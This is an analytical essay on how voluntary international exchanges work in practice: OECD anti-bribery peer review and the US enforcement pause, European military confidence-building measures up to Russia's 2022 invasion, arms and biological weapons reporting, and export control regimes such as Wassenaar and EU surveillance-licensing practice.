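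The order's title alone raised a legal problem. *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, contrasts the new American policy with Article 5 of the convention, which forbids considerations of national economic interest from influencing the investigation or prosecution of foreign bribery. New guidelines of 9 June 2025 restarted enforcement but told prosecutors to limit burdens on American companies abroad and to consider whether a bribe had harmed "specific and identifiable" American companies or individuals. *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, suggests that other parties to the convention could call this a breach of Article 5. The Justice Department meanwhile closed several investigations, ended four settlements with companies early and proposed to withdraw its attachés from eight countries,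 including France, Britain and Germany. Some of these decisions may not have resulted from the order, since some of the companies had met the terms of their settlements.

The Working Group discussed the order at its March 2025 meeting, a month after the president signed it. According to its public record, the United States gave an oral update, other parties expressed concern about the consequences for the convention, and the Group invited the United States to report back in June. Norway, Spain and Denmark received stronger responses at the same meeting. This may be because the stronger measures are meant for countries that persistently fail to act on an evaluation, and the American policy was new. Tact may be another reason, since delegates told Jongen that countries with close ties to a reviewed state sometimes try to soften the recommendations it receives.

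In June, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division led the delegation to Paris, and the agenda included time for an American report. That month the Group also sent a high-level mission to Switzerland, another leading enforcer, to press for larger corporate fines and whistleblower protection, according to MLex's *Switzerland risks diminished role in foreign-bribery enforcement, OECD group says* (2025).

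Outsiders spoke more bluntly. Drago Kos and Mark Pieth, both former chairs of the Working Group, joined Bonucci and others in a letter to the US attorney general, arguing that weaker enforcement would expose American companies to more demands for bribes, according to the International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. Mondaq's *The European Response to DOJ's FCPA Enforcement Pause* reports that the UK Anti-Corruption Coalition urged the British government to increase its support for the Working Group.

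The pressure does not seem to have restored the old practice. Bonucci and Maia Daniel found that by August 2026 the United States had visibly reduced its caseload and its engagement with the Group. Prosecutors still pursue some individuals. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company pleaded guilty that month to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, but the government had announced those charges in 2013.

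Enforcement might have fallen further without the convention. The timing of the guidelines that restarted it is weak evidence of influence from abroad. They appeared just before the Group's June meeting, but the executive order had already called for new guidance. President Trump had also criticised the law in his first term, yet enforcement stayed robust then, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review*. The treaty and the reviews were much the same in both terms, so the difference probably came from domestic politics. The United States had also prosecuted foreign bribery for two decades before any peer reviewed it, so its leadership is poor evidence that peer review works.

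The case also shows a gap in the review timetable. The United States had finished its Phase 4 review and two-year follow-up, and the Group was still designing Phase 5 in 2026. A country that changes course between rounds faces questions at a plenary but has no examiners reviewing it. Bonucci and Maia Daniel therefore want the Group to examine countries more or less closely depending on their current direction rather than their reputation.

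So far, other parties have not obviously relaxed enforcement since the US pause, although they should have begun to if they had enforced only because the United States did. British, French and Swiss prosecutors announced a joint taskforce in March 2025, France settled a case with Estonian and Ukrainian help later that year, and in May 2026 Britain agreed its first deferred prosecution agreement for foreign bribery in five years. (Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend charges while a company pays a penalty and reforms.) The taskforce has no shared jurisdiction, however. Bribery cases also take years, so these settlements largely reflect investigations that began before the pause, and any loosening elsewhere would show up later.

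Countries are still asking to join. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally applied in 2025. But countries must accept the convention to become OECD members, so an application may reflect interest in membership more than concern about bribery.

### Publication, no veto and repeat visits

All parties undergo the same kind of review, so comparing countries cannot show which of its features matter. The evidence on this question comes from participants' accounts and a few national histories.

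The evidence is strongest for requiring states to return for further review. When Jongen's interviewees talked about peer pressure, they most often mentioned the threat of a repeat evaluation or of measures that people at home would notice. Regular reporting also lets pressure build over several meetings, whereas after a single visit a government could wait for attention to pass. It works partly because it takes up officials' time, which even a ministry with no interest in tackling bribery would rather save.

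Publication seems to matter mainly when something else has already drawn attention to the subject. Germany prosecuted more after a bribery scandal at the electronics company Siemens, and one delegate half-seriously hoped for a similar scandal at home. After a scandal, a published report gives reformers a list of what to change and a respectable outside source to cite against reluctant colleagues. Without one, the press may ignore the report. Delegates still care about publicity, and one said the Group sometimes spends longer negotiating the wording of a press release than the evaluation itself.

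Britain is the most frequently cited success. Jongen credits its Bribery Act to the Group's threat to blacklist British companies, though she also notes that a bribery scandal came first. The newspaper article she cites for the threat concerns delays in bringing the Act into force. It dates from January 2011, about nine months after Parliament passed the Act, so that warning could have affected only when the law took effect. Earlier criticism from the Group may have helped get it passed, but the effect of that criticism is hard to separate from that of the scandal.

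The lack of a veto probably works indirectly, by allowing a report to be critical enough for the other two features to matter. This is an inference from how the procedure works, since no participant could say what a report would have looked like with a veto. The inference is reasonable because delegates already try hard to influence the wording.

It is therefore fairly certain that these features put pressure on the officials who attend, but much less certain that they increase prosecutions. The Vietnamese study cannot show which of them, if any, led companies to bribe less. States could agree to publish reports and give up their veto without a treaty. Repeat visits are harder to adopt, because a government in a voluntary exchange can refuse the second one.

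## The record of military confidence-building measures in peace and crisis

Voluntary exchange should suit military confidence-building better than bribery reviews, because neighbours that both want peace probably need reassurance about each other's intentions. European states have used military confidence-building measures for fifty years, through good and bad relations. In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine with forces whose movements it had refused to explain.

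### From Helsinki to Vienna

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement between the United States, Canada and nearly every European state, contained the first European set of these measures. Darilek recounts in *East–West Confidence-Building* that neither superpower really welcomed them. Neutral states insisted on them because they resented their exclusion from the force talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. States were to give the others 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops, but this was voluntary. Inviting observers was also optional, and no state had a right to inspect. The Soviet Union applied the measures only within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

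Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, calls the results generally disappointing. Warsaw Pact notices were incomplete, and its invitations mostly left out NATO countries. In the spring of 1981, when the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's communist government, four Pact armies exercised on Polish territory without notice, supposedly because fewer than 25,000 troops took part. The Soviet Union's notice of another exercise that autumn omitted the number of troops, apparently about 100,000, and described an area roughly as large as Poland. The purpose was to frighten the Poles, which a vague notice of huge manoeuvres can do quite well.

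The Stockholm Document of 1986 required states to give notice of certain military activities and allowed any state that doubted another's compliance to demand an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours of the request and admit inspectors within 36, and they could stay for 48 hours. It could refuse only if it had already accepted three inspections that year or if events beyond its control (force majeure) prevented one. States also exchanged calendars of the next year's exercises and had to announce any exercise with more than 75,000 troops two years ahead.

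The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets, visits to check those data, and a procedure for questioning a neighbour about unusual military activity. States then revised it four times.

| Document | Notice of exercises | Observers | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | Voluntary, 21 days ahead, above 25,000 troops | Voluntary | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | Compulsory, 42 days ahead, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 17,000 troops | Up to three inspections a year |
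| Vienna, 1990 | Same | Same | Adds up to 15 visits a year to check declared units |
| Vienna, 1992 | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Same, with multinational teams possible |
| Vienna, 1994 | Adds 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Adds the same numbers | Same |
| Vienna, 1999 and 2011 | Same | Same | More detailed procedures |

The 1992 Vienna Document also limited each state to one exercise with more than 40,000 troops every two years, and the 1999 version changed this to every three years. Both kept an exemption from the Stockholm Document. If a government called an exercise without warning its own troops, it had to notify other states only when the exercise began. Darilek points out that a state could still use these surprise exercises to intimidate a neighbour during a crisis.

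### Why compliance improved after 1986

Lachowski finds no major breaches between the Stockholm agreement and the end of the Cold War. In 1987 European states held 48 exercises large enough to require notice, and 25 of these were Warsaw Pact exercises. The new rules may explain this compliance, since inspectors could now catch a state that broke them. But the Soviet government had also changed. The Stockholm talks began in January 1984, during a political stalemate that ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and adopted a policy of openness. His government accepted foreign inspectors, so it was probably willing to follow the rest of the agreement too.

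Rules and relations both improved in the late 1980s, so their effects in that period cannot be separated. Other periods help a little. In the mid-1970s, relations were fairly good but the rules were weak, and the Soviet bloc disclosed little. After 2014, the rules were much stronger but relations were bad, and Russian compliance declined. This pattern suggests that strong rules improve disclosure among states that are already fairly willing, but cannot replace that willingness. The inference rests on only a few periods, which also differed in many other ways.

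There is less evidence that the measures created trust. Darilek, who is broadly sympathetic to them, concludes that the negotiations did not produce fundamental political change in Europe, and he links the large cuts in conventional forces agreed in 1990 to the revolutions in Eastern Europe. But he credits the measures with getting secretive armed forces used to announcing their plans. The talks also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other arms control had stalled, and this kept a channel open for the later agreements.

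Counting exercises cannot settle the question either. The number of exercises large enough to require notice fell from 48 in 1987 to 10 in 1990 and one in 2003. In 1990 governments cancelled or shrank 17 of the 21 major activities they had planned. Lachowski attributes the decline to the collapse of the Soviet bloc, smaller budgets and armies, and the growing use of computer simulations. Nearly all European states accepted the same measures at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare their disputes with those of similar European neighbours that lacked the measures.

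### Questions without answers in the 1990s

The war in Yugoslavia was the first serious test of the procedure for questioning a neighbour about its military activity. After Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June 1991, the Yugoslav army moved to take control of their borders. Austria and Italy demanded an explanation, and Yugoslavia replied within the required 48 hours. Austria found the answer inadequate and called a meeting of all the states, which on 1 July urged a ceasefire and the return of troops to barracks. The war continued. Following the procedure did not restrain the Yugoslav army, and the need for consensus let Yugoslavia's government block resolutions it disliked.

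In December 1994 Russia moved troops into Chechnya, a region seeking independence, without giving the notice the Vienna Document required. It argued that the rules did not apply to a domestic crisis and that journalists were providing enough transparency. The other governments rejected both arguments, and Russia eventually accepted that the rules were relevant. When the second Chechen war began in 1999, Russia notified the other governments of its operations and later declared how many troops and weapons it had there. Criticism from other states may have changed what Russia disclosed, but it did not stop Russia from fighting the second war.

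Some failures had less to do with secrecy than with a lack of capacity. Several Central Asian and Caucasian states joined in 1992 with little experience of arms control and little money for it. Uzbekistan refused two American inspections in 2000, citing organisational and financial problems, and Tajikistan refused a Spanish one. Other members organised seminars and offered help, which makes sense if states fail for lack of capacity, but the help did not always work. By early 2023, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan had submitted no data for years, according to Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). Capacity was not the only obstacle, since Uzbekistan also cited security concerns and restricted inspections near its border with Afghanistan.

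### Staying under the thresholds

The notification thresholds have not changed since 1992, although armies have shrunk. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed requiring notice of activities involving 5,000 or more troops, but the states could not agree. NATO had resisted very low thresholds in the early 1990s because they would interfere with daily training, and the United States repeatedly blocked Soviet and Russian proposals to cover naval forces. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* acknowledges that the thresholds reflect the conditions of 1992 and that lower ones would greatly improve early warning.

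A government can hold a large exercise without observers in several ways. Rosa-Hernández's *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (2023) describes NATO's complaint that Russia often divided a large exercise into parts, each below the 13,000 troops at which it would have to invite observers. The rules made this possible because they count only troops under a single operational command. Russia also described some of the parts as "snap" exercises, which fall under the old exemption for alerts. Russia replied that advance notice would spoil a surprise test of readiness.

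The dispute predates the collapse in relations. In 1999 Germany questioned Russia about Zapad-99, an exercise that reportedly involved up to 50,000 troops from five military districts, and Russia answered that the exercise had not reached the threshold for notification. Downs and colleagues would expect this behaviour when a promise is easy to keep. Russia could claim to comply with the text while its neighbours learned little about the exercises that worried them most.

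Troop counts also miss exercises for headquarters staff, which involve few soldiers. The OSCE illustrates the danger of misreading military activity with a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders took for possible cover for a nuclear strike. That exercise mainly rehearsed command procedures, so a threshold based on troops and tanks would probably not have covered it. The example supports the general case for explaining military activity, but it provides little evidence about how well the Vienna Document would have worked.

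Attempts to update the document failed because the two sides were never interested at the same time. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia proposed changes several times before 2014, when the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had in 2007 suspended a separate treaty limiting conventional forces. NATO members later became willing, but Russia then said they must first end their policy of containment. In 2019 Germany and 33 other states submitted a package of changes, which Russia rejected.

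### February 2022

Inspections had already become rarer by then, because many states stopped hosting them in 2020, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia cooperated in part at first. When Ukraine asked about a build-up near its border in the spring of 2021, Russia said it had no obligation to answer, but it let Swiss inspectors visit Voronezh and Belgorod, two regions near Ukraine.

In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect Russian activity before Russia's joint exercise with Belarus. Russia refused, citing the pandemic, and then announced that it would accept no more inspections or visits. Latvia's defence ministry said the pandemic had not stopped Russia from mobilising and moving troops on a large scale.

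Two sets of questions followed in February. Pozirk's *Baltic States request OSCE meeting with the delegation of Belarus* (2022) reports that on 9 February Lithuania, on behalf of the three Baltic states, asked Belarus about the exercise, which was due to run from 10 to 20 February. The Baltic governments found the reply unsatisfactory and requested a meeting. Belarus attended on 14 February, but the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) says that attending did not mean it accepted that the procedure applied.

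Ukraine put its questions to Russia on 11 February, and Russia had 48 hours to reply. Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up* quotes Ukraine's foreign minister saying that Russia had failed to respond and that Ukraine would therefore ask for a meeting with Russia and all the other states. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reports that Russia formally replied on 14 February, denying that it was carrying out any significant activity that required notice and saying it would not attend any meetings. TASS's *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless* quotes a statement in which Russia's delegation in Vienna called the exercises "routine and scheduled".

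Delegations from 44 states took part in the consultations, but Russia stayed away. It also missed a joint meeting on 18 February to which all the members were invited. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records Ukraine's estimate that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops and more than 1,800 tanks near the border and in occupied Crimea. Even the lower troop figure is 14 times the threshold for notice. Canada's delegation complained that Russia regularly inspected other countries while obstructing inspections of its own forces. Ukraine asked Russia to withdraw and to supply details of its units, locations and dates, but Russia invaded six days later.

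### Willing states and early warning

In a statement published by the OSCE (2022), Lithuania told the other delegations that the procedure works only if the state being questioned engages with it properly. On this view, the measures can reassure governments that want reassurance but cannot restrain one that has decided on war. Alyson Bailes, then director of the research institute SIPRI, made a similar judgement in her preface to Lachowski's book, describing the measures as weakest during local and internal conflicts.

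The Balkans offer the best case against a narrow version of this view. After the war in Bosnia, former enemies who had little trust in each other began inspecting each other's military sites in 1996. According to the OSCE, they had destroyed over 6,500 heavy weapons by November 1997 and over 10,000 by 2026, after more than 830 inspections. But the peace accords set binding limits on weapons, NATO had troops on the ground, and the OSCE coordinated the inspections for years. Distrustful states can therefore make inspections work if they have accepted a settlement and outsiders help to run the inspections, but a voluntary exchange usually provides much less than that.

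Supporters can also defend the measures as a source of warning. Darilek describes the dilemma they create for an attacker, who can let inspectors in and risk discovery or keep them out and lose some of the surprise, because the refusal is itself a warning. Russia refused inspections in January 2022, more than a month before it attacked Ukraine, and its absence from the February meetings made an innocent explanation harder to believe. Canada's delegation argued that a government that was really sending its troops home could easily have said how many were leaving and when.

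A refused inspection is stronger evidence of a planned attack when peaceful states rarely refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a neighbour puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent and thinks a state planning one would refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time. If peaceful states refuse 5 percent of the time, a refusal raises the neighbour's estimate to 67 percent. If they refuse 30 percent of the time, it rises only to 25 percent. The pandemic suspensions mattered because, once many governments had stopped hosting inspectors for health reasons, a refusal on those grounds was weaker evidence of a hidden plan.

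Governments also had other sources of warning. Canada cited commercial satellite images that showed more units arriving, and Ukraine drew its troop estimates from several sources. Rosa-Hernández seems right that the document did little to prevent the invasion but made it easier for governments to expose the build-up publicly, which could have helped them persuade hesitant allies. The procedure could not show whether Russia would attack, and Ukraine's delegate still said on 18 February that diplomacy would prevail, although diplomats may say this whatever they expect.

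The measures were originally meant to prevent accidental war, but this benefit is the hardest to observe because a misunderstanding that a notice clears up seldom leaves a record. A deliberate war is not evidence that the measures fail to prevent accidental ones. The invasion does show that they cannot turn an aggressive state into one that needs only reassurance to cooperate, and that an aggressive state can delay the response by calling its preparations routine exercises.

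### The exchange without Russia

In January 2023 Russia announced that it would not share its yearly data on its forces. It blamed the Czech Republic, which had suspended its own commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had said it would not take part that year. It argued that any Russian report would reach both countries. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) quotes Russia's envoy justifying the decision on grounds of reciprocity. Russia's defence minister had already said in August 2022 that, without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence.

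Most other states kept reporting after Russia, which has the largest army in the region, stopped. By February 2023, 50 of the 57 had supplied their data and four more, including Ukraine, had done so late. The United States said it was still sending its information to every participant, including Russia. If each state had answered a lapse with a lapse, as in the repeated game, the others might have stopped too. They may have continued because the data take little effort to supply and are still useful to one another. Withholding them from Russia would also achieve little, since Belarus, a close Russian ally, could pass them on, as Rosa-Hernández notes.

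The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, Russia had not implemented the document since March 2022, and Armenia and Azerbaijan were implementing it only in part. Other states were still carrying out many inspections and visits, some under bilateral agreements. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has separate Vienna Document entries for Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan. Participating states promised to reissue the document at least every five years but have not done so since 2011.

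Small signs of renewed interest appeared in 2026. In February the United States and Russia agreed to reopen a channel between senior commanders that they had suspended in the autumn of 2021, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, Jan. 30–Feb. 6, 2026*. In March the U.S. Mission to the OSCE (2026) supported modernising the Vienna Document. Norway's briefing for Russia before the Cold Response exercise that winter shows that a state may keep informing a neighbour that no longer informs it. The briefing served Norway's own interest, because a Russian misreading of the exercise would have endangered Norway whether or not Russia reciprocated.

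### Reports and lists outside Europe

Two worldwide exchanges ask for much less information than the Vienna Document, and many governments still do not take part. Since the early 1990s the UN has invited all its members to report each year to its Register of Conventional Arms on their imports and exports of major weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. More than 110 governments a year reported in the early 2000s, but the number later fell to well under half of the UN's 193 members. China stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms deliveries to Taiwan in the Register.

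The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. For about three decades, fewer than half did so in a typical year, and the share has reached about half only recently.

When a government reports no arms transfers, others can compare that claim with its suppliers' reports. A missing report is harder to interpret, because the government may have something to hide or may have no official with the time to fill in the form. Even a full report doesn't prove good conduct. The Soviet Union submitted reports on its biological activities in the late 1980s while running a huge secret biological weapons programme, whose existence Russia acknowledged in 1992. Participation figures therefore measure diplomatic habit and administrative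 capacity better than they measure safety.

India and Pakistan have maintained a much narrower exchange. Under an agreement signed in 1988, each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and on 1 January every year they exchange lists of their locations. The exchanges began in 1992 and continued through the nuclear tests of 1998, the Kargil war of 1999 and the military standoff of 2001 and 2002. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, and on 1 January 2026 they exchanged the lists again.

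The practice is unusually durable because it serves both governments and requires little of them. Neither would gain from radioactive contamination near its own border, and neither has to reduce its arsenal, change its doctrine or admit inspectors. The agreement is a treaty, so a legal duty may also help to keep the lists coming. The exchanges have not made the two countries' nuclear policies visibly safer or more alike, and both countries have enlarged their arsenals since the exchanges began. They probably have a smaller but still worthwhile benefit, since in a war neither side could bomb a listed site and plausibly claim not to have known what was there.

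## Export control groups: shared lists compared with national law

Unlike India and Pakistan, which exchange lists without having to agree on their contents, members of export control groups negotiate a single list of dangerous goods, down to the technical details. Each government then decides how to apply it. If voluntary exchange can make written rules similar anywhere, it should do so in these groups.

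### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use (civil and military) goods such as lasers and advanced computers. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee through which the United States and 16 allies restricted exports to communist countries. Wassenaar began work in 1996 with Russia as a founding member, and according to the Arms Control Association, it is not aimed at any region or group of states. It now has 42 members, including most industrialised countries but not China or Israel.

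The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods. Experts from the member governments review the entries each year, and a plenary meeting in Vienna, usually in December, adopts the changes that all 42 members agree on. Entries define products by their technical characteristics, so a small change to a threshold can decide whether an exporter needs a licence.

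Members also tell each other about their arms transfers and about the dual-use exports to non-members that they have approved or refused. Their licensing and enforcement officers meet once a year to compare experience, and members write good-practice guidelines. The OECD examines each member's record on bribery and publishes the findings, but nobody does the same for export controls in these groups.

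The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that members cannot block each other's export licences, which can frustrate governments that oppose a sale. In 2018 the Dutch company ASML received a Chinese order for a machine that makes the most advanced computer chips. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, and the United States reportedly campaigned against the sale, but the decision belonged to the Dutch government.

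Three other groups work in a similar way. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025) and sets rules for trade in nuclear material, equipment and technology. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, covers materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, has 35 members and covers missiles, drones and their parts.

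### Matching lists

National lists converge because members copy the agreed text into their laws. In the EU, the Commission puts the changes agreed in all four groups into a common list of more than 1,800 items, which binds all 27 member states. The Wassenaar changes of late 2023 took effect in the EU about eleven months later, on 8 November 2024. The next update followed in November 2025, and *Check your material master*, by the customs software company AEB, reports another on 19 November 2026.

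In the environmental study by Holzinger and colleagues, contact between governments did not bring exact limits closer together. Export control lists, by contrast, match even on the numbers, probably because members negotiate one text instead of learning about each other's rules and then writing their own. Agreeing on a common list is also partly a coordination problem, since exporters and customs officers save work when countries describe a product the same way.

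Voluntary exchange deserves only part of the credit for the convergence of national control lists. Twenty-six of the 42 Wassenaar members belong to the EU, where applying the common list is a legal duty. Cyprus, the one EU state outside the Arrangement, has to apply it too. Admission also has a selection effect. The admission criteria listed by the World Trade Organization (WTO) include whether an applicant already uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its national controls, so a new member's list may have converged before it joined.

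The groups also influence non-members, because the lists are public and outsiders copy them. Singapore, Taiwan and Israel have adopted similar controls, and China has taken some entries, including drones, from the Wassenaar list.

*Revising export control lists* (2018) stresses that companies, regulators and other states interpret even identical entries differently.

Licensing is closer to a free-riding problem, and sharing information about refusals can make free-riding more tempting. Suppose one member refuses to sell a machine to a suspicious buyer and notifies the others. The notice is meant to warn their officials that the buyer may be dangerous, but they also learn that the buyer still needs a machine. Nothing in the Arrangement stops another member from selling the buyer one. EU law protects national authorities better against being undercut, since they can look up each other's refusals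 of essentially identical exports and consult the state that refused.

### Intrusion software

Controls on spyware show how much governments can differ after agreeing on a text. After the uprisings in Arab countries in the early 2010s, researchers and campaigners found that governments there had bought surveillance tools from European companies. At their December 2013 plenary, Wassenaar members added systems for monitoring internet traffic and items related to intrusion software to the dual-use list. Intrusion software lets an operator secretly enter a phone or computer remotely to take data or switch on its microphone.

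The EU added both to its list at the end of 2014, about a year after the plenary, which is its normal pace. The United States did not add them until 2021. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, traces the delay to a dispute over what the text covered. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the 2013 agreement. Companies, security researchers and campaign groups objected that it was too broad. They feared it might require export licences for the routine work of defending networks, which includes breaking into them to test them and sharing details of flaws, sometimes across borders.

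The government dropped the proposal and renegotiated with the other Wassenaar members. In 2016 and 2017 they agreed to exempt disclosing software flaws and responding to cyberattacks. The United States put the amended controls into its own rules in 2021, eight years after the original agreement and nearly seven after the EU.

Politics explains much of the gap. European firms had sold the tools behind the scandals, so European politicians were keen to act. In the United States, the affected industry organised first. Procedure probably mattered too. The EU adopts a whole year's changes in one act, which the European Parliament and the national governments have two months to oppose. The Commerce Department opened a single contested entry to public comment, giving critics a chance to study its wording. The comment process also revealed a flaw that the Wassenaar negotiators had missed.

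The agreement therefore eventually brought the two sides together, but on a narrower rule than the one the EU had first adopted. This rule would score lower on strictness, but it may still have made people safer, because researchers who can report flaws freely help to close the holes that spyware uses. The slowest member also influenced the others, changing the common standard before accepting it.

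### Who gets a licence

Readers can learn little from the text of the entries about which exports governments allow. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), EU governments received 320 applications to export surveillance items in 2024, 18 of them for intrusion software. They granted 293 licences and refused 13, approving about 96 percent of the applications they decided, compared with 94 percent in 2023. A high approval rate may mean that officials are lenient, or that exporters don't apply when they expect a refusal.

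The totals do not show which country approved which tool for which buyer. Human Rights Watch, a campaign organisation, asked all 27 governments for their figures, as it describes in *Looking the Other Way* (2026). Seven supplied figures. Others had nothing to report, and France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, some of the largest exporters, refused or did not answer.

The figures that arrived showed that between 2020 and 2023 Bulgaria allowed exports of intrusion software, interception systems and other surveillance tools to Azerbaijan and 20 other countries. Security researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities spying on journalists and activists. Poland allowed the export of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. The Bulgarian government replied that it does not permit exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, and the Polish government said its review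 had found no risk of misuse. The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* describes licences that came to light later and identifies the seller named in them as Circles, a company in Bulgaria affiliated with the maker of the Pegasus spyware.

Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on how an official interprets the words "specially designed" in a definition. For example, the Swedish company MSAB sells tools that extract data from locked phones. The Swedish licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the controls because they were not specially designed for covert surveillance.

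This evidence shows that some governments approve sales that others might well refuse. It does not include a case in which one EU state refused a buyer and another supplied the same tool, which would be the clearest proof that licensing varies. Secrecy makes such a case hard to find. The Commission defends the secrecy partly by arguing that detailed figures could help exporters undercut states that refuse licences. That fear is reasonable when states can free-ride on others' restraint, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether undercutting happens. The Commission has little power to settle the matter itself. According to The Record's *Bulgaria allowed surveillance tech firm to sell to repressive regimes*, the Commission told Human Rights Watch that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions".

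### Membership and trade

Few researchers have measured whether membership changes what states export. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) did so in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. In data for 1965 to 2010, they found that countries in the same export control group traded considerably more with each other than non-members did. The increase was about as large as the one associated with a preferential trade agreement, although it varied between groups.

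A likely explanation is that members license sales to each other more readily because they trust the buyer's government to control re-exports. If so, sharing practices brings commercial benefits, which give states a reason to join and keep their lists up to date.

Selection is a serious problem for this result, since friendly, industrialised countries tend to join the same groups and would trade heavily anyway. Fan and colleagues' data include NATO membership, which helps to separate the effect of a military alliance from that of an export control group. A gravity model can also allow for lasting features of a pair of countries, such as a common border, but changes in their relations are harder to allow for. In the 1990s, for example, Eastern European countries joined the groups and traded more with Western Europe, and their move towards the West could have caused both.

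The result also concerns total trade among members. A group that aims to keep dangerous goods from outsiders could increase that trade without stopping any shipments to weapons programmes.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares monthly exports of semiconductor products before and after the United States unilaterally restricted sales to China. American chip exports fell, while exports of chip-making equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Chinese firms may have been stocking up because they expected other governments to follow, so the rise does not prove that foreign suppliers replaced American ones. But it suggests that the American restrictions did little to restrain other countries' exports.

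### One veto among 42

The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so any member can veto changes to its lists. According to *Export Controls Beyond Security*, Russia has often used its veto since 2022 to block controls on technologies that matter to its armed forces, and has reportedly used the group's information exchange to gather intelligence. The other members cannot expel Russia because the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need Russia's vote.

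A veto helped players cooperate in Lippert and Tremewan's experiment, where a player who rejected a deal also lost a share of the gains. Russia loses nothing when it blocks a control meant to keep technology from its own army, so the result is closer to the weak minimum that Schmidt and Ockenfels expected from a large group.

Other members responded by acting outside the group. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists new national controls during 2024 in France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway, among others. Most covered quantum computers, advanced chips or the equipment to make them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states were adopting controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed within the Arrangement. Russia could block changes to the common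 list, but members still drew much of the content of their national lists from the technical work done in Vienna.

On 6 September 2024 the United States began to require licences for exports of 24 technologies, but it exempted exports to countries with equivalent controls. Japan, Australia and nine European countries qualified at first for at least some of the technologies. The exemption gave other governments an incentive to adopt matching rules, because their countries could then get American products without waiting for licences. The quick appearance of similar controls in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that governments had persuaded each other. Some governments had acted before September, however, and may have shared the same worries about Russia and China.

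The EU's list had long followed what the four groups agreed, but that changed a year later. The update the Commission adopted on 8 September 2025 also covered risks that EU governments wanted to address but on which the groups had not reached unanimity, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. These controls became binding in all 27 member states on 15 November 2025.

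The Arrangement itself still works on less contested subjects. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions neither quantum computers nor advanced chips. Members evidently still value a common list enough to maintain it, even though the technologies that most worry many of them are on other lists.

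### Differences inside the EU

EU states share a binding list, but their national rules differ where EU law gives them a choice. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (May 2026) sets out these choices by country. Several concern goods not on the list. EU law requires a licence for such goods if the authorities warn the exporter that the buyer may misuse them, and a state may also require one if the exporter has grounds to suspect misuse.

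| Optional national rule | States that have it | States that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for unlisted goods when the exporter suspects a weapons or military use | 16 | 11 |
| Licence for unlisted surveillance tools when the exporter suspects repression or serious abuses | 10 | 17 |
| Wider controls on arranging sales of unlisted goods between other countries | 15 | 12 |

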